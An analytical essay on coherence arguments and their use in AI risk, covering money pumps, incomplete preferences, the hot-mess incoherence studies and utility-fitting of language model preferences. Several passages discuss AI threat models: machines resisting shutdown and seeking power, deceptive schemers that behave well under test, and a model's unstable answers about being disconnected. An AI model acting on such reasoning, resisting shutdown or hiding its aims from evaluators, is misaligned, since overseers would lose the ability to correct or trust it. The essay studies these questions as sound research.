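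| Dutch book theorem | An agent who will take any bet that its degrees of belief make look fair | Someone can sell it bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief violate the probability axioms |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | No other policy is at least as good in all circumstances and better in some, if and only if the agent maximises expected utility with some probability for every circumstance |

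Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness requires an agent, given any two gambles, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Independence implies that someone who prefers Rome to the mountains also prefers a coin toss between Rome and home to one between the mountains and home. Continuity excludes infinitely strong preferences. If home is best and the mountains worst, some gamble between the two must be better than Rome, and another must be worse. Neither their theorem nor Savage's refers to losses.

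The Dutch book theorem shows that incoherent degrees of belief can lead to a certain loss. The person who was 70% confident of rain and 40% confident of no rain would pay 70p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains and 40p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, so she would pay £1.10 for a certain £1. But the theorem restricts only degrees of belief, and someone whose degrees of belief are coherent can still have preferences like Maurice's. The complete class theorem comes closest to what a coherence argument needs, but it assumes completeness and transitivity, which are part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

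Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He aims to show that anyone who violates an axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for what they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they would face. Thornley points out that these arguments depend on assumptions about how agents choose, so they are not theorems. They also depend on how the outcomes are described. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so we have to know whether Maurice cares about cowardice before we can apply one of these arguments to him.

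### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley's main target is completeness, which Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume. Suppose a woman must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer it, just as she would prefer the larger of two piles of cash if a dollar were added to one of two equal piles. If the extra dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think such gaps are ubiquitous in ordinary life, although orthodox decision theory treats people who have them as irrational.

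The money pump for completeness starts with the woman holding the egg and a dollar. She has no preference between these and the album, so she might trade them for the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she might then trade the album for the egg. She would end up with the egg she started with and a dollar less.

But nothing in her preferences forces her to make either trade. According to the blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson himself calls this case an "almost-money-pump". Thornley suggests she adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, she will refuse to trade the album for the egg alone.

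This policy never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could make her act against a preference only if it ruled out B for being worse than A while she preferred B to C. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, so she would not have turned A down.

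Maurice can't follow the policy without acting against one of his preferences. When the agent offers to send him home for the third £1, he prefers going home to Rome. But the policy forbids him to accept, because he would end up at home £3 poorer, which he likes less than staying at home for nothing, the option he turned down at the start. So Thornley's argument works for people with gaps in their preferences but not for people with circular ones.

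Some critics reply that agents with gaps in their preferences would tend to fill them by committing in advance to trades that benefit them over time. Thornley answers that these critics consider only a short-sighted rule, under which an agent refuses a trade whenever the new option ranks below what it already holds on any of its several scales of value. He agrees that this rule can lead to avoidable losses, but his own policy doesn't. Another critic challenged him to describe a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem foolish. The request is fair, but Thornley doesn't need such an example to show that the money pump fails.

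An observer may have trouble detecting a gap. Suppose she sees the woman give up the egg and a dollar for the album, then refuse to give up the album for the egg. Someone who preferred the album would do the same. The observer could learn more by starting the woman with the album on another occasion, or by adding dollars. But the observer could also distinguish "the egg" from "the egg, after turning down the egg and a dollar", and then find complete preferences that fit everything the woman does. When Thornley says that no agent with gaps can be represented as maximising expected utility, he is talking about the agent's preferences. The agent's behaviour may fit many such representations.

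### The creature that twitches

Thornley wrote about these theorems because researchers concerned with AI had relied on them for years. In outline, the researchers argued that sufficiently advanced machines won't accept avoidable losses and will therefore maximise expected utility. They concluded that such machines are likely to pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being switched off.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace illustrates his view with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. It may want only to make exactly these twitches, as in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate interpretations. If even this creature maximises expected utility, then knowing that a machine does so too doesn't help us predict how it will behave or show that it will be dangerous.

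Grace thinks this reasoning proves too little, because coherence could make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules none out completely. She also thinks that finding a coherent explanation for an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent is coherent, since that depends on what the agent actually believes and prefers. If the twitching creature has other preferences that twitching frustrates, it has a reason to change, even if its twitches fit some utility function perfectly.

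In her more realistic example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less than she had for $5. The assistant is wasting money by its own standards if it wants the user to have a gym, a good membership and money, but weighs these differently in different comparisons. It might instead like spending money in this sequence, or enjoy agreeing with sales staff.

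Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to stay, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Grace expects incoherent agents to change in a similar way, becoming more effective at something close to what they already wanted. A creature that gives between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value some particular sequence of trades.

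### What a preference is inside a machine

Shah replied that he had been arguing against a different claim, that intelligence alone shows that a machine cares about anything. He agrees that if a machine already cares about fairly simple things, we can learn something from coherence arguments about how it would pursue them. He and Grace turned out to disagree very little about what intelligence alone shows. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, applies the arguments only to agents that already have some kind of preferences.

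Richard Ngo thinks the bigger problem is that nobody has explained what those preferences are in a real system. Grace says they are internal and distinct from behaviour, but in a footnote she suggests that part of an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thinks Shah's objection also applies to this definition, because it relies on behaviour.

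Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but they don't have health points inside them. Another commenter replied that it would still be a great advance to prove that doctors should allocate care as if patients had health points. Ngo agreed that this could help doctors allocate care, but thought it would mislead anyone trying to design an artificial liver.

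Shah is right that Grace doesn't say how to find the preferences, and her car example assumes that we can ask the passengers. But her definition is more demanding than he allows. We can predict what the creature would do in new circumstances from a tendency that shows up across many circumstances, but not from a utility function that rewards only these particular twitches. To identify such a tendency, however, observers must decide which circumstances are alike and which outcomes are the same, and these are the questions that arose about Maurice.

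Ngo had noticed this in earlier work. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if her preferences concern only where she is, but perhaps not if they concern whole journeys, since she may like travelling in a circle. Restricting preferences to the state of the world at a given time would exclude some reasonable aims. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book in every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to show whether she has succeeded. Strictly speaking, the traveller also never returns to the same state, because she is older when she comes back.

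Coherence is a real constraint when preferences are restricted to final states. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates this with a game in which a player starts with a number below 100 and has ten turns to change it. Only the last number affects the score. From 23, the player can move to 25, 22 or 70, or stay put. A program that plans ahead stores an estimate of the best final score it can reach from each number at each turn. Its estimate for 23 at one turn must equal the highest of its estimates for 23, 25, 22 and 70 at the next. This holds whatever score each final number earns. If the estimates break this rule, a program that acts on them isn't reliably maximising any score that depends only on the last number.

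The same restriction excludes a policy of always swapping a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, unless all three are worth the same. So Shah's objection doesn't show that coherence is always an empty requirement. But this result depends on the post's assumption that only the final state matters. The post acknowledges that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. Someone who wants to get out of debt and to act honourably along the way would violate the restriction without making a mistake.

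An investigator could apply this check to a program by reading its stored estimates, if she knew that they were estimates of value and which final outcomes they concerned. She can look this up in a game that somebody designed, but in a trained neural network she would have to interpret what she found, as with the unlabelled quantities in Alice's head during the poker game.

### Why change in the direction of coherence?

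Suppose we do know what an agent prefers, and its preferences are circular. Grace has asked why such an agent should want to become more coherent rather than less. Before any redescription, Maurice can regard losing £3 as a waste, but he can also regard it as the result of three swaps, each of which he considered an improvement. Both judgements come from his own preferences, and nothing said so far explains why he should trust the first.

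Grace's own example is someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This person can combine these judgements to treat $1 and $2 as equally good. If they value a loaf of bread at $2, it is worth both one apple and two apples to them. The confusion spreads to everything they compare with money, so they can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace has the impression that people do become more coherent over time, but she doesn't think coherence arguments explain this.

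Worsnip's account suggests that preferences are, by nature, states we are disposed to revise when we see that they clash. If so, Maurice will tend to drop one when he sees the whole circle, even if he hasn't first decided that losing £3 is bad. But this explains a move towards coherence only in agents whose states have that nature, so we would need to show that a machine's states do before expecting the same from it.

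The people who build or use a machine can have reasons to correct it regardless of its point of view. The gym member is paying $6 for less than she had for $5, and she will want a better assistant. Competition may also favour machines that waste less. But AI Impacts observes that a user mainly wants the machine's preferences to match hers. Grace imagines an AI that pays $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays even though its owner has just refused to pay $13. If the AI really cares about Tuesdays, its preferences are coherent, but the owner will still want to change them.

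AI Impacts lists several conditions for an agent to make itself coherent. The agent must be able to detect its incoherence, risk losing enough to care about it, treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences. Grace notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, but she doesn't think this tells us much about machines, which may be easier to change.

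### Losses by whose standards?

Suppose we have good evidence that Maurice cares only about where he spends the week and how much money he has. He has never minded looking like a coward, and he now says he gave that reason only because it sounded better than having none. In that case, his three swaps left him worse off by his own standards, and he should change at least one preference, though the argument doesn't determine which. It also doesn't show that he should maximise expected utility, because he could break the circle and still have gaps in his preferences or violate independence. The arguments against gaps and against violating independence need further assumptions, and Thornley has given good reasons to doubt the argument against gaps.

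Circular trading by a machine is easiest to assess when its designers have specified the goal. If a program is designed to maximise an account's balance at the end of the year, and it trades in circles and pays a fee each time, it is failing at its task. The designers can expect to improve it by stopping the circular trades, without settling whether the program wants anything. Bad trades are harder to assess when nobody has specified the goal. A language model that loses points through a series of offers has failed by its own standards only if it wanted the points.

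A coherence argument can't supply the missing interpretation. An observer who sees Maurice pay £3 to end up at home could conclude that his preferences are circular, or that he cares about something besides money and destinations. If she assumes that he must be coherent, she will choose the second explanation, but she still won't know whether he cares about courage, the pleasure of dealing with travel agents, or something else. Similarly, if she assumes that an advanced machine will be coherent, she still can't infer whether it will seek power or just twitch on the ground.

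She can learn more by finding a situation in which the explanations predict different hopes. Suppose Maurice's employer assigns holidays by lottery, giving each employee either a week at home or a week in the mountains. If the draw sends Maurice home, he hasn't refused the mountains. So if he preferred the mountains because refusing them would be cowardly, he should now hope for home. If he simply prefers the mountains whenever the alternative is home, he should hope for the mountains. His expression when he opens the envelope would be some evidence, provided he tends to look relieved when he gets what he wants.

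## Sixty entities ranked by coherence: is a smarter agent less coherent?

In a 2023 blog post called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, he wrote, yet they pursue inconsistent goals, change them and sabotage themselves. His proposal conflicts with coherence arguments about advanced AI, which suggest that avoidable losses push agents towards coherence, in which case smarter agents should be more coherent.

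Sohl-Dickstein had in mind the argument that a machine much smarter than us, with a goal slightly different from ours, would pursue its goal so single-mindedly that it might overthrow governments along the way. Such a machine would have to be far more coherent than any person or institution, as well as far smarter. He wanted some evidence about whether intelligence and coherence go together, so he asked people he knew to rank things.

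### The survey

He recruited 14 acquaintances who had a PhD or were working towards one, and who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments, 60 entities in all. Five people, one of whom had also made a list, sorted the 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence.

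The intelligence question was about capability, and raters were told to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein worded the coherence question in three ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous: how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function, how well its behaviour matches a consistent set of goals, and to what degree it is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

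As a precaution, he didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, gave each of them the entities in a random order, and never asked the same person about both intelligence and coherence.

When he averaged the rankings, the entities rated more intelligent were also rated less coherent. This held among living creatures (including people), among organisations and among machine learning models. At the same level of rated intelligence, the raters thought models far less coherent than living creatures. But comparisons between groups are unreliable. At least one rater didn't know how to compare a company with a person, and ranked every organisation as smarter than every individual because organisations are made of people.

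The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein points out that the trend is larger than the error bars on the averages. However, those error bars show only how much the averages might change with other similar raters, not whether the raters were all answering the same question. If four of the six took "coherent" to mean "easy to sum up" and two took it to mean "doesn't get in its own way", the average would mostly reflect the four. Sohl-Dickstein says the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the question measured. He also calls the survey a pilot experiment, which seems right given that it had six raters, all from his own circle.

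### Crows and sea anemones

Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand fewer of the things they do because they are smarter. A sea anemone mostly stays in place and stings what touches it, so we can easily say what its behaviour is for. If a crow hides a nut, digs it up and hides it somewhere else, this looks like wasted effort to anyone who didn't notice another crow watching the first time.

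Davidson and the other philosophers of interpretation argue that an incoherent agent is hard to interpret. Here the inference is reversed, because an observer who can't interpret the crow concludes that it is incoherent. The wording of the question encourages this, since how well we can explain behaviour depends on how much we know. The raters can't have been judging whether the behaviour maximises some utility function, because any behaviour does. Presumably they were judging how easily they could think of a simple utility function, which is harder when an animal's behaviour is more varied.

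To find out whether raters are detecting incoherence or just failing to understand, an experimenter needs animals whose goals she already knows, so she would have to program them. Suppose she makes three:

- a plain animal that walks to the nearest food and eats it
- an elaborate animal that hides its food, and moves it if a rival was watching
- a muddled animal that does the same but often moves the food back to where the rival saw it

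She shows films of all three to two groups of raters. She tells only one group what the animals want and what they can see.

If ignorance produced the survey's pattern, the uninformed raters will rate the elaborate animal much less coherent than the plain one, while the informed raters will rate those two equally and mark down only the muddled one. If even the informed raters rate the elaborate animal below the plain one, they are counting complexity itself as incoherence, and telling them more about the animal won't correct that. But if the uninformed raters also mark down only the muddled animal, people can apparently recognise self-defeating behaviour without much help, and the survey becomes more credible.

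This would be evidence about raters rather than crows. To study the animals themselves, Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring how much of a scarce resource, such as time or food, an animal spends on activities that don't help it survive or reproduce. He admits it is unclear whether play or courtship displays should count as waste. The same problem arises with the nut, because a biologist who missed the watching rival would also record the second hiding place as waste. The biologist would rely less on impressions than the raters did, but would still have to interpret the crow's behavior.

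### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic on a measure for language models that needs no raters. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model many times and compare its answers with a known correct answer. They divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

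Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how far the individual answers spread around their own average. Error-incoherence, as they now call their measure, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The table shows how this works when the correct answer is 10.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Error-incoherence |
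|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 10, 14 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The models in the top two rows are equally wrong overall, but one makes the same mistake every time while the other's mistakes vary. The model in the bottom row is right three times out of four and still scores 0.75, because the score depends on the pattern of the errors, not their size.

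Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If the correct answer is 10, averaging 6 and 14 gives 10, but averaging any number of 14s gives 14. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this on science questions. They note that averaging is less useful for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of the formula designed for probabilities. For programming tasks, they record whether each attempt passes or fails each of a set of automatic tests. For any single test, error-incoherence therefore equals the proportion of attempts that pass it. For example, if a model passes a test in 24 of 30 attempts, the error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 0.8.

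Suppose two models each fail 20% of the time on a task with ten tests. The first always passes the same eight tests and always fails the other two, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each test in 80% of its attempts, so its error-incoherence is 0.8. If the second model improves to 95% on every test, its error-incoherence rises to 0.95. High error-incoherence may therefore just mean that a model can pass every test but occasionally fails one.

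### Longer reasoning

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested three leading models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They gave the models graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, bugs to fix in real software, and questions about safety, such as the model's attitude to its own survival. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they varied the example questions shown before each one, so part of the variance reflects sensitivity to those examples.

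These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average, and found that error-incoherence rose with length across the models and tasks they tested. It also rose with the number of actions a model took on a software task.

Models reason for longer on harder questions and make more mistakes on them, but that alone doesn't make their errors more incoherent. A hard question can attract the same wrong answer every time, which would lower error-incoherence. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

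The LessWrong post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look right, while a long argument can make a case for more of them. The scatter would then be due to the questions, whichever model was answering. This explanation is consistent with the correlation, but it means we can't conclude from the correlation that models become muddled as they think.

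Another result in the paper suggests that long reasoning doesn't cause the incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning made the answers less consistent, a larger allowance should have increased error-incoherence. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that something has already gone wrong.

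*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes between a model that loses track of something it read earlier, a model that never looks for information it needs, and a model whose values are wrong. To detect the first, it proposes repeating the crucial information just before the model decides. If the model then corrects itself, an interpreter can infer that it probably had the right aim and forgot a fact. The post predicts that forgetting will explain most of the scatter, but this is so far only a guess.

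### Larger models

The results on size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models did better on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became less scattered on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors stayed about as scattered or became slightly more so, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on these general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models didn't show the increase on the hardest ones. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

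Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so scatter made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues infer that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

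LessWrong user RobertM objects to this inference in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that a small network keeps making the same error because it can't do any better, not because it is pursuing a different goal. This seems right, since bias is supposed to represent the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but a consistent lack of skill also produces it.

RobertM also complains that the paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". By RobertM's reading, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of this question show a robust increase. But one of those is his own survey from 2023, and the other is the set of small networks. The results for real language models, the third setting, are mixed. His claim that greater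 size doesn't consistently make errors less scattered is better supported.

### Rocks and schemers

RobertM mainly objects that "incoherence" ordinarily means something else. RobertM says that by the paper's definition, a rock is extremely coherent, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. Sohl-Dickstein agrees about the broken model but says the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies what the rock is supposed to do. That is correct, but it doesn't do much to answer the objection, because if we specify that the rock should roll uphill, it will fail in exactly the same way every time and still count as coherent.

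Scattered outputs don't show a lack of purpose either. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. An ideal player of rock, paper, scissors plays each move a third of the time, so her errors would look badly scattered if we scored her against a single "correct" move.

The survey has a similar problem. RobertM thinks it shows, if anything, that what the raters called coherence is unrelated to an agent's ability to harm others. Another commenter remarks that a civilisation of orcas would be safer living next to nematodes than next to humans, even if nematodes are more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this in 2023, when he suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 90% of them coherently has an effectiveness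 of 9, while one with 100 units that applies only half has an effectiveness of 50. The less coherent agent is far more dangerous if its aims conflict with ours.

### What follows about risk

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In an accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. RobertM thinks the experiments couldn't have justified this conclusion, whatever their results.

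A commenter argues, reasonably, that scattered failures are some evidence that a capable agent does not have a wrong goal. An agent with a wrong goal would have no reason to vary what it achieved, except where randomising helps, so its failures should be consistent. Sohl-Dickstein similarly argues that a model whose errors are almost all variance is much less worrying, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next.

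But this works only if the agent had a chance to pursue its goal during the test. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with known correct answers, and they believe the models' training had broadly rewarded the right behaviour on those tasks. They say that bias might come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. So we can learn little about such cases from scattered errors on science questions.

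The same point applies to the dispute about deceptive schemers, models that behave well under test while planning to do something else later. RobertM says the paper basically assumes they don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would show up as bias, since it consistently achieves an outcome we don't want. But the bias would appear only if the test included the occasion when the schemer acted. As RobertM notes in the comments, a schemer could seem friendly and make scattered mistakes while researchers were measuring it.

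Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect scatter. Among systems that change over time according to some rule, those that optimise a fixed goal are extremely rare, so getting one should take considerable effort. RobertM quotes an AI model's reply that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, yet language models write it because people trained them to. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says this was his point, since developers have to work for every such property. He adds that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' errors but hardly try to change how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. The rarity of optimisers therefore gives us little reason to expect either bias or variance to dominate those errors.

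Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of very advanced systems better than thought experiments do. He notes that trends in models' overall error have often held from toy systems up to intelligent models, which is a fair reason to trust measurements of overall error. But as model size increases, error-incoherence falls on easy questions and stays flat or rises on hard ones, so it is unclear which trend to extrapolate.

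He conceded that parts of the blog post were sloppy, apologised for them and revised the post. The wording of *The Hot Mess of AI* also changed, from "incoherence" in the conference abstract to "error-incoherence" in the current version. One of the researchers suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. Using that name from the start would have prevented much of the argument.

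### Three things called coherence

In these disputes, "coherence" can mean steady outputs, pursuit of one goal, or attitudes that fit together. An agent can have any one of these without the others.

| | Steady outputs | Pursues one goal | Attitudes fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that prints 14 whatever the question | Yes | No | It has none |
| An ideal player of rock, paper, scissors | No | Yes | Yes |
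| David Lewis walking to the same shop every day while holding inconsistent beliefs about Princeton's streets | Yes | Yes | No |
| A woman who divides her free time between a choir, a garden and her grandchildren as the mood takes her | No | No | Yes |

The 2026 paper measures only how steady a model's errors are. The survey's questions about a single utility function and a consistent set of goals mostly concern the pursuit of one goal. As a commenter on RobertM's post says, they suggest an agent that wants something specific and well defined, so a thermostat ranks as more coherent than Google. Self-undermining behaviour is different from having several goals. Pia undermines herself when she sets an alarm every night and turns it off every morning, whereas the woman with the choir and the garden has several goals that don't interfere with one another. A rater who had both women in mind could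 hardly have given one answer that fit all three wordings, which may be one reason the raters disagreed so much.

Neither study measures whether an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together, which is what coherence arguments are about. Larger models could make more scattered errors and also have fewer circular preferences. The paper's measure compares answers with a target the experimenters chose, so it can't show that a model has failed by its own standards. A model that answers 14 every time may believe that the answer is 14 or may want to mislead us, and the bias is the same either way, as with Sally and the tomato.

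Still, an interpreter needs some consistency to get started. Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about disconnecting it, with two possible answers, A and B. They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. The model switched between A and B on almost every attempt. The question never changed, so an interpreter can't explain the switches by anything the model had read. The model may be close to indifferent, or it may have no preference about disconnection at all, and she can't tell which from these answers. If it had chosen A every time, she would have had a pattern to explain, and she would then want to swap the labels and reword the question to see whether the model was choosing an outcome or just the letter A.

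## A language model questioned in different wordings: are there attitudes to interpret?

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries, two countries at a time. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle every time. On a four-point scale without a middle, its answers favoured some countries over others. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and ran everything three times, for 330 answers per scale. A habit of favouring the country listed first would have cancelled out, so something else must explain the ranking.

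Sonnet 4 changed its answer about being disconnected even though the question stayed the same. GPT-4o's answers changed when the question changed, which gives an interpreter more evidence. She could explain the change in several ways, and each explanation leads her to expect something different.

| Reading | What happened | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable attitude | The new scale changed what GPT-4o preferred | Its other choices in the same conversation change too |
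| Stable attitude, badly measured | GPT-4o's view stayed the same, but one scale couldn't express it | Other ways of asking agree with one another |
| Several characters | Different questions prompted GPT-4o to play different people | Answers fit together within a conversation and change with cues about who is speaking |
| No attitude | GPT-4o produced text that suited each question | The answers predict nothing else that it does |

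People can behave like this too. Someone asked which of two strangers she would save may say she doesn't mind, and then pick the one who looks like her sister if we insist. We wouldn't conclude that she has no attitudes, but we know a great deal about her besides these two answers.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

The countries came from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They saw this as one sign of a wider pattern, in which language models have coherent values that become more coherent as the models improve.

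They described two possible states of the world and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The main set contained 500 descriptions, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 23 models. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders.

They then assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around an average, and looked for the averages and spreads that best matched the answers. If outcome x has average μx and variance σx², the model should prefer x to y with probability

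P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose a car has an average of 1, a kayak has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the car with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. This method treats an occasional choice of the kayak as noise.

To measure the fit, Mazeika and colleagues checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the model's preferred option in comparisons they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The researchers also checked sets of three outcomes for circles like Maurice's. A model that answered at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

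So the larger models clearly weren't answering at random, but many of the comparisons may have been easy. A model can easily be consistent in preferring a fall in global poverty to a kayak, and a kayak to an asteroid strike. Circular preferences are more likely among outcomes of similar value.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the forced choices predict answers to other kinds of question. But naming a painting is still only an answer to a question about preferences, and the model gives up nothing by naming one.

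A good fit doesn't show whose preferences the utilities describe, either. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various American politicians and worked out utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. If a model can produce orderly but very different sets of preferences when asked to play different people, the preferences it expresses by default may also belong to a character, the assistant its developers trained it to play.

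### Ten lives for one

Mazeika and colleagues derived the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives from fitted curves. For each country, they modelled the utility of N lives as a·ln(N) + b, where a is how strongly utility responds to the number of lives and b is the utility of one life. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b.

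Suppose the gap is 0.23, which is small on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. The exchange rate is then about 1.3 lives to one if a is 1, but about ten to one if a is 0.1. So a shocking exchange rate can mean that a model's preferences depend heavily on nationality, or it can reflect a different defect, in which they depend slightly on nationality and hardly at all on how many people are involved.

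Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking of countries depends largely on how the question is asked. That is plausible, but the neutral answers could come from training, since developers have good reason to discourage an assistant from ranking people by nationality. Mazeika and colleagues say that GPT-4o may deny such a preference when asked outright, and that the preference appears only in the pattern of its choices.

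A better test would ask GPT-4o to choose between saving ten American lives and one Japanese life on the five-point scale. If the exchange rate is right, it should have no preference. If it values all lives equally, it should choose to save the ten. If it answers "No preference" both at ten to one and at a hundred to one, the answer is probably just a polite refusal to compare.

### When a model always answers A

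Models sometimes pick "A" whichever option has that label. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. The researchers suggest that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it can't say so directly.

Their main evidence is that averaging the two orders, so that a constant "A" counts as a 50–50 split, makes utilities fit much better. But averaging would improve the fit just as much if the model had a bias towards "A" that decided its answer whenever its preference was weak. On both explanations, the model values the car and $3,000 similarly, which may be all an interpreter needs to know.

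It matters more whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences, like the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If it is indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,100. If it keeps answering "A" from $2,000 to $6,000, it seems more likely that it can't compare the two. Either case can produce a 50–50 split, so a method that fits a single number to each outcome will hide any gaps.

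The theory about "A" is also hard to reconcile with the comparison of countries. Khan and colleagues used both orders, so if GPT-4o were indifferent between nationalities and expressed this by favouring one position, the countries should have scored equally on the four-point scale, but they didn't. Either GPT-4o has some weak preference that shows only when it has to choose, or it doesn't always express indifference by favouring one position.

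### How much the wording matters

The two studies seem to disagree about stability in general. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and inserted long stretches of software code. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

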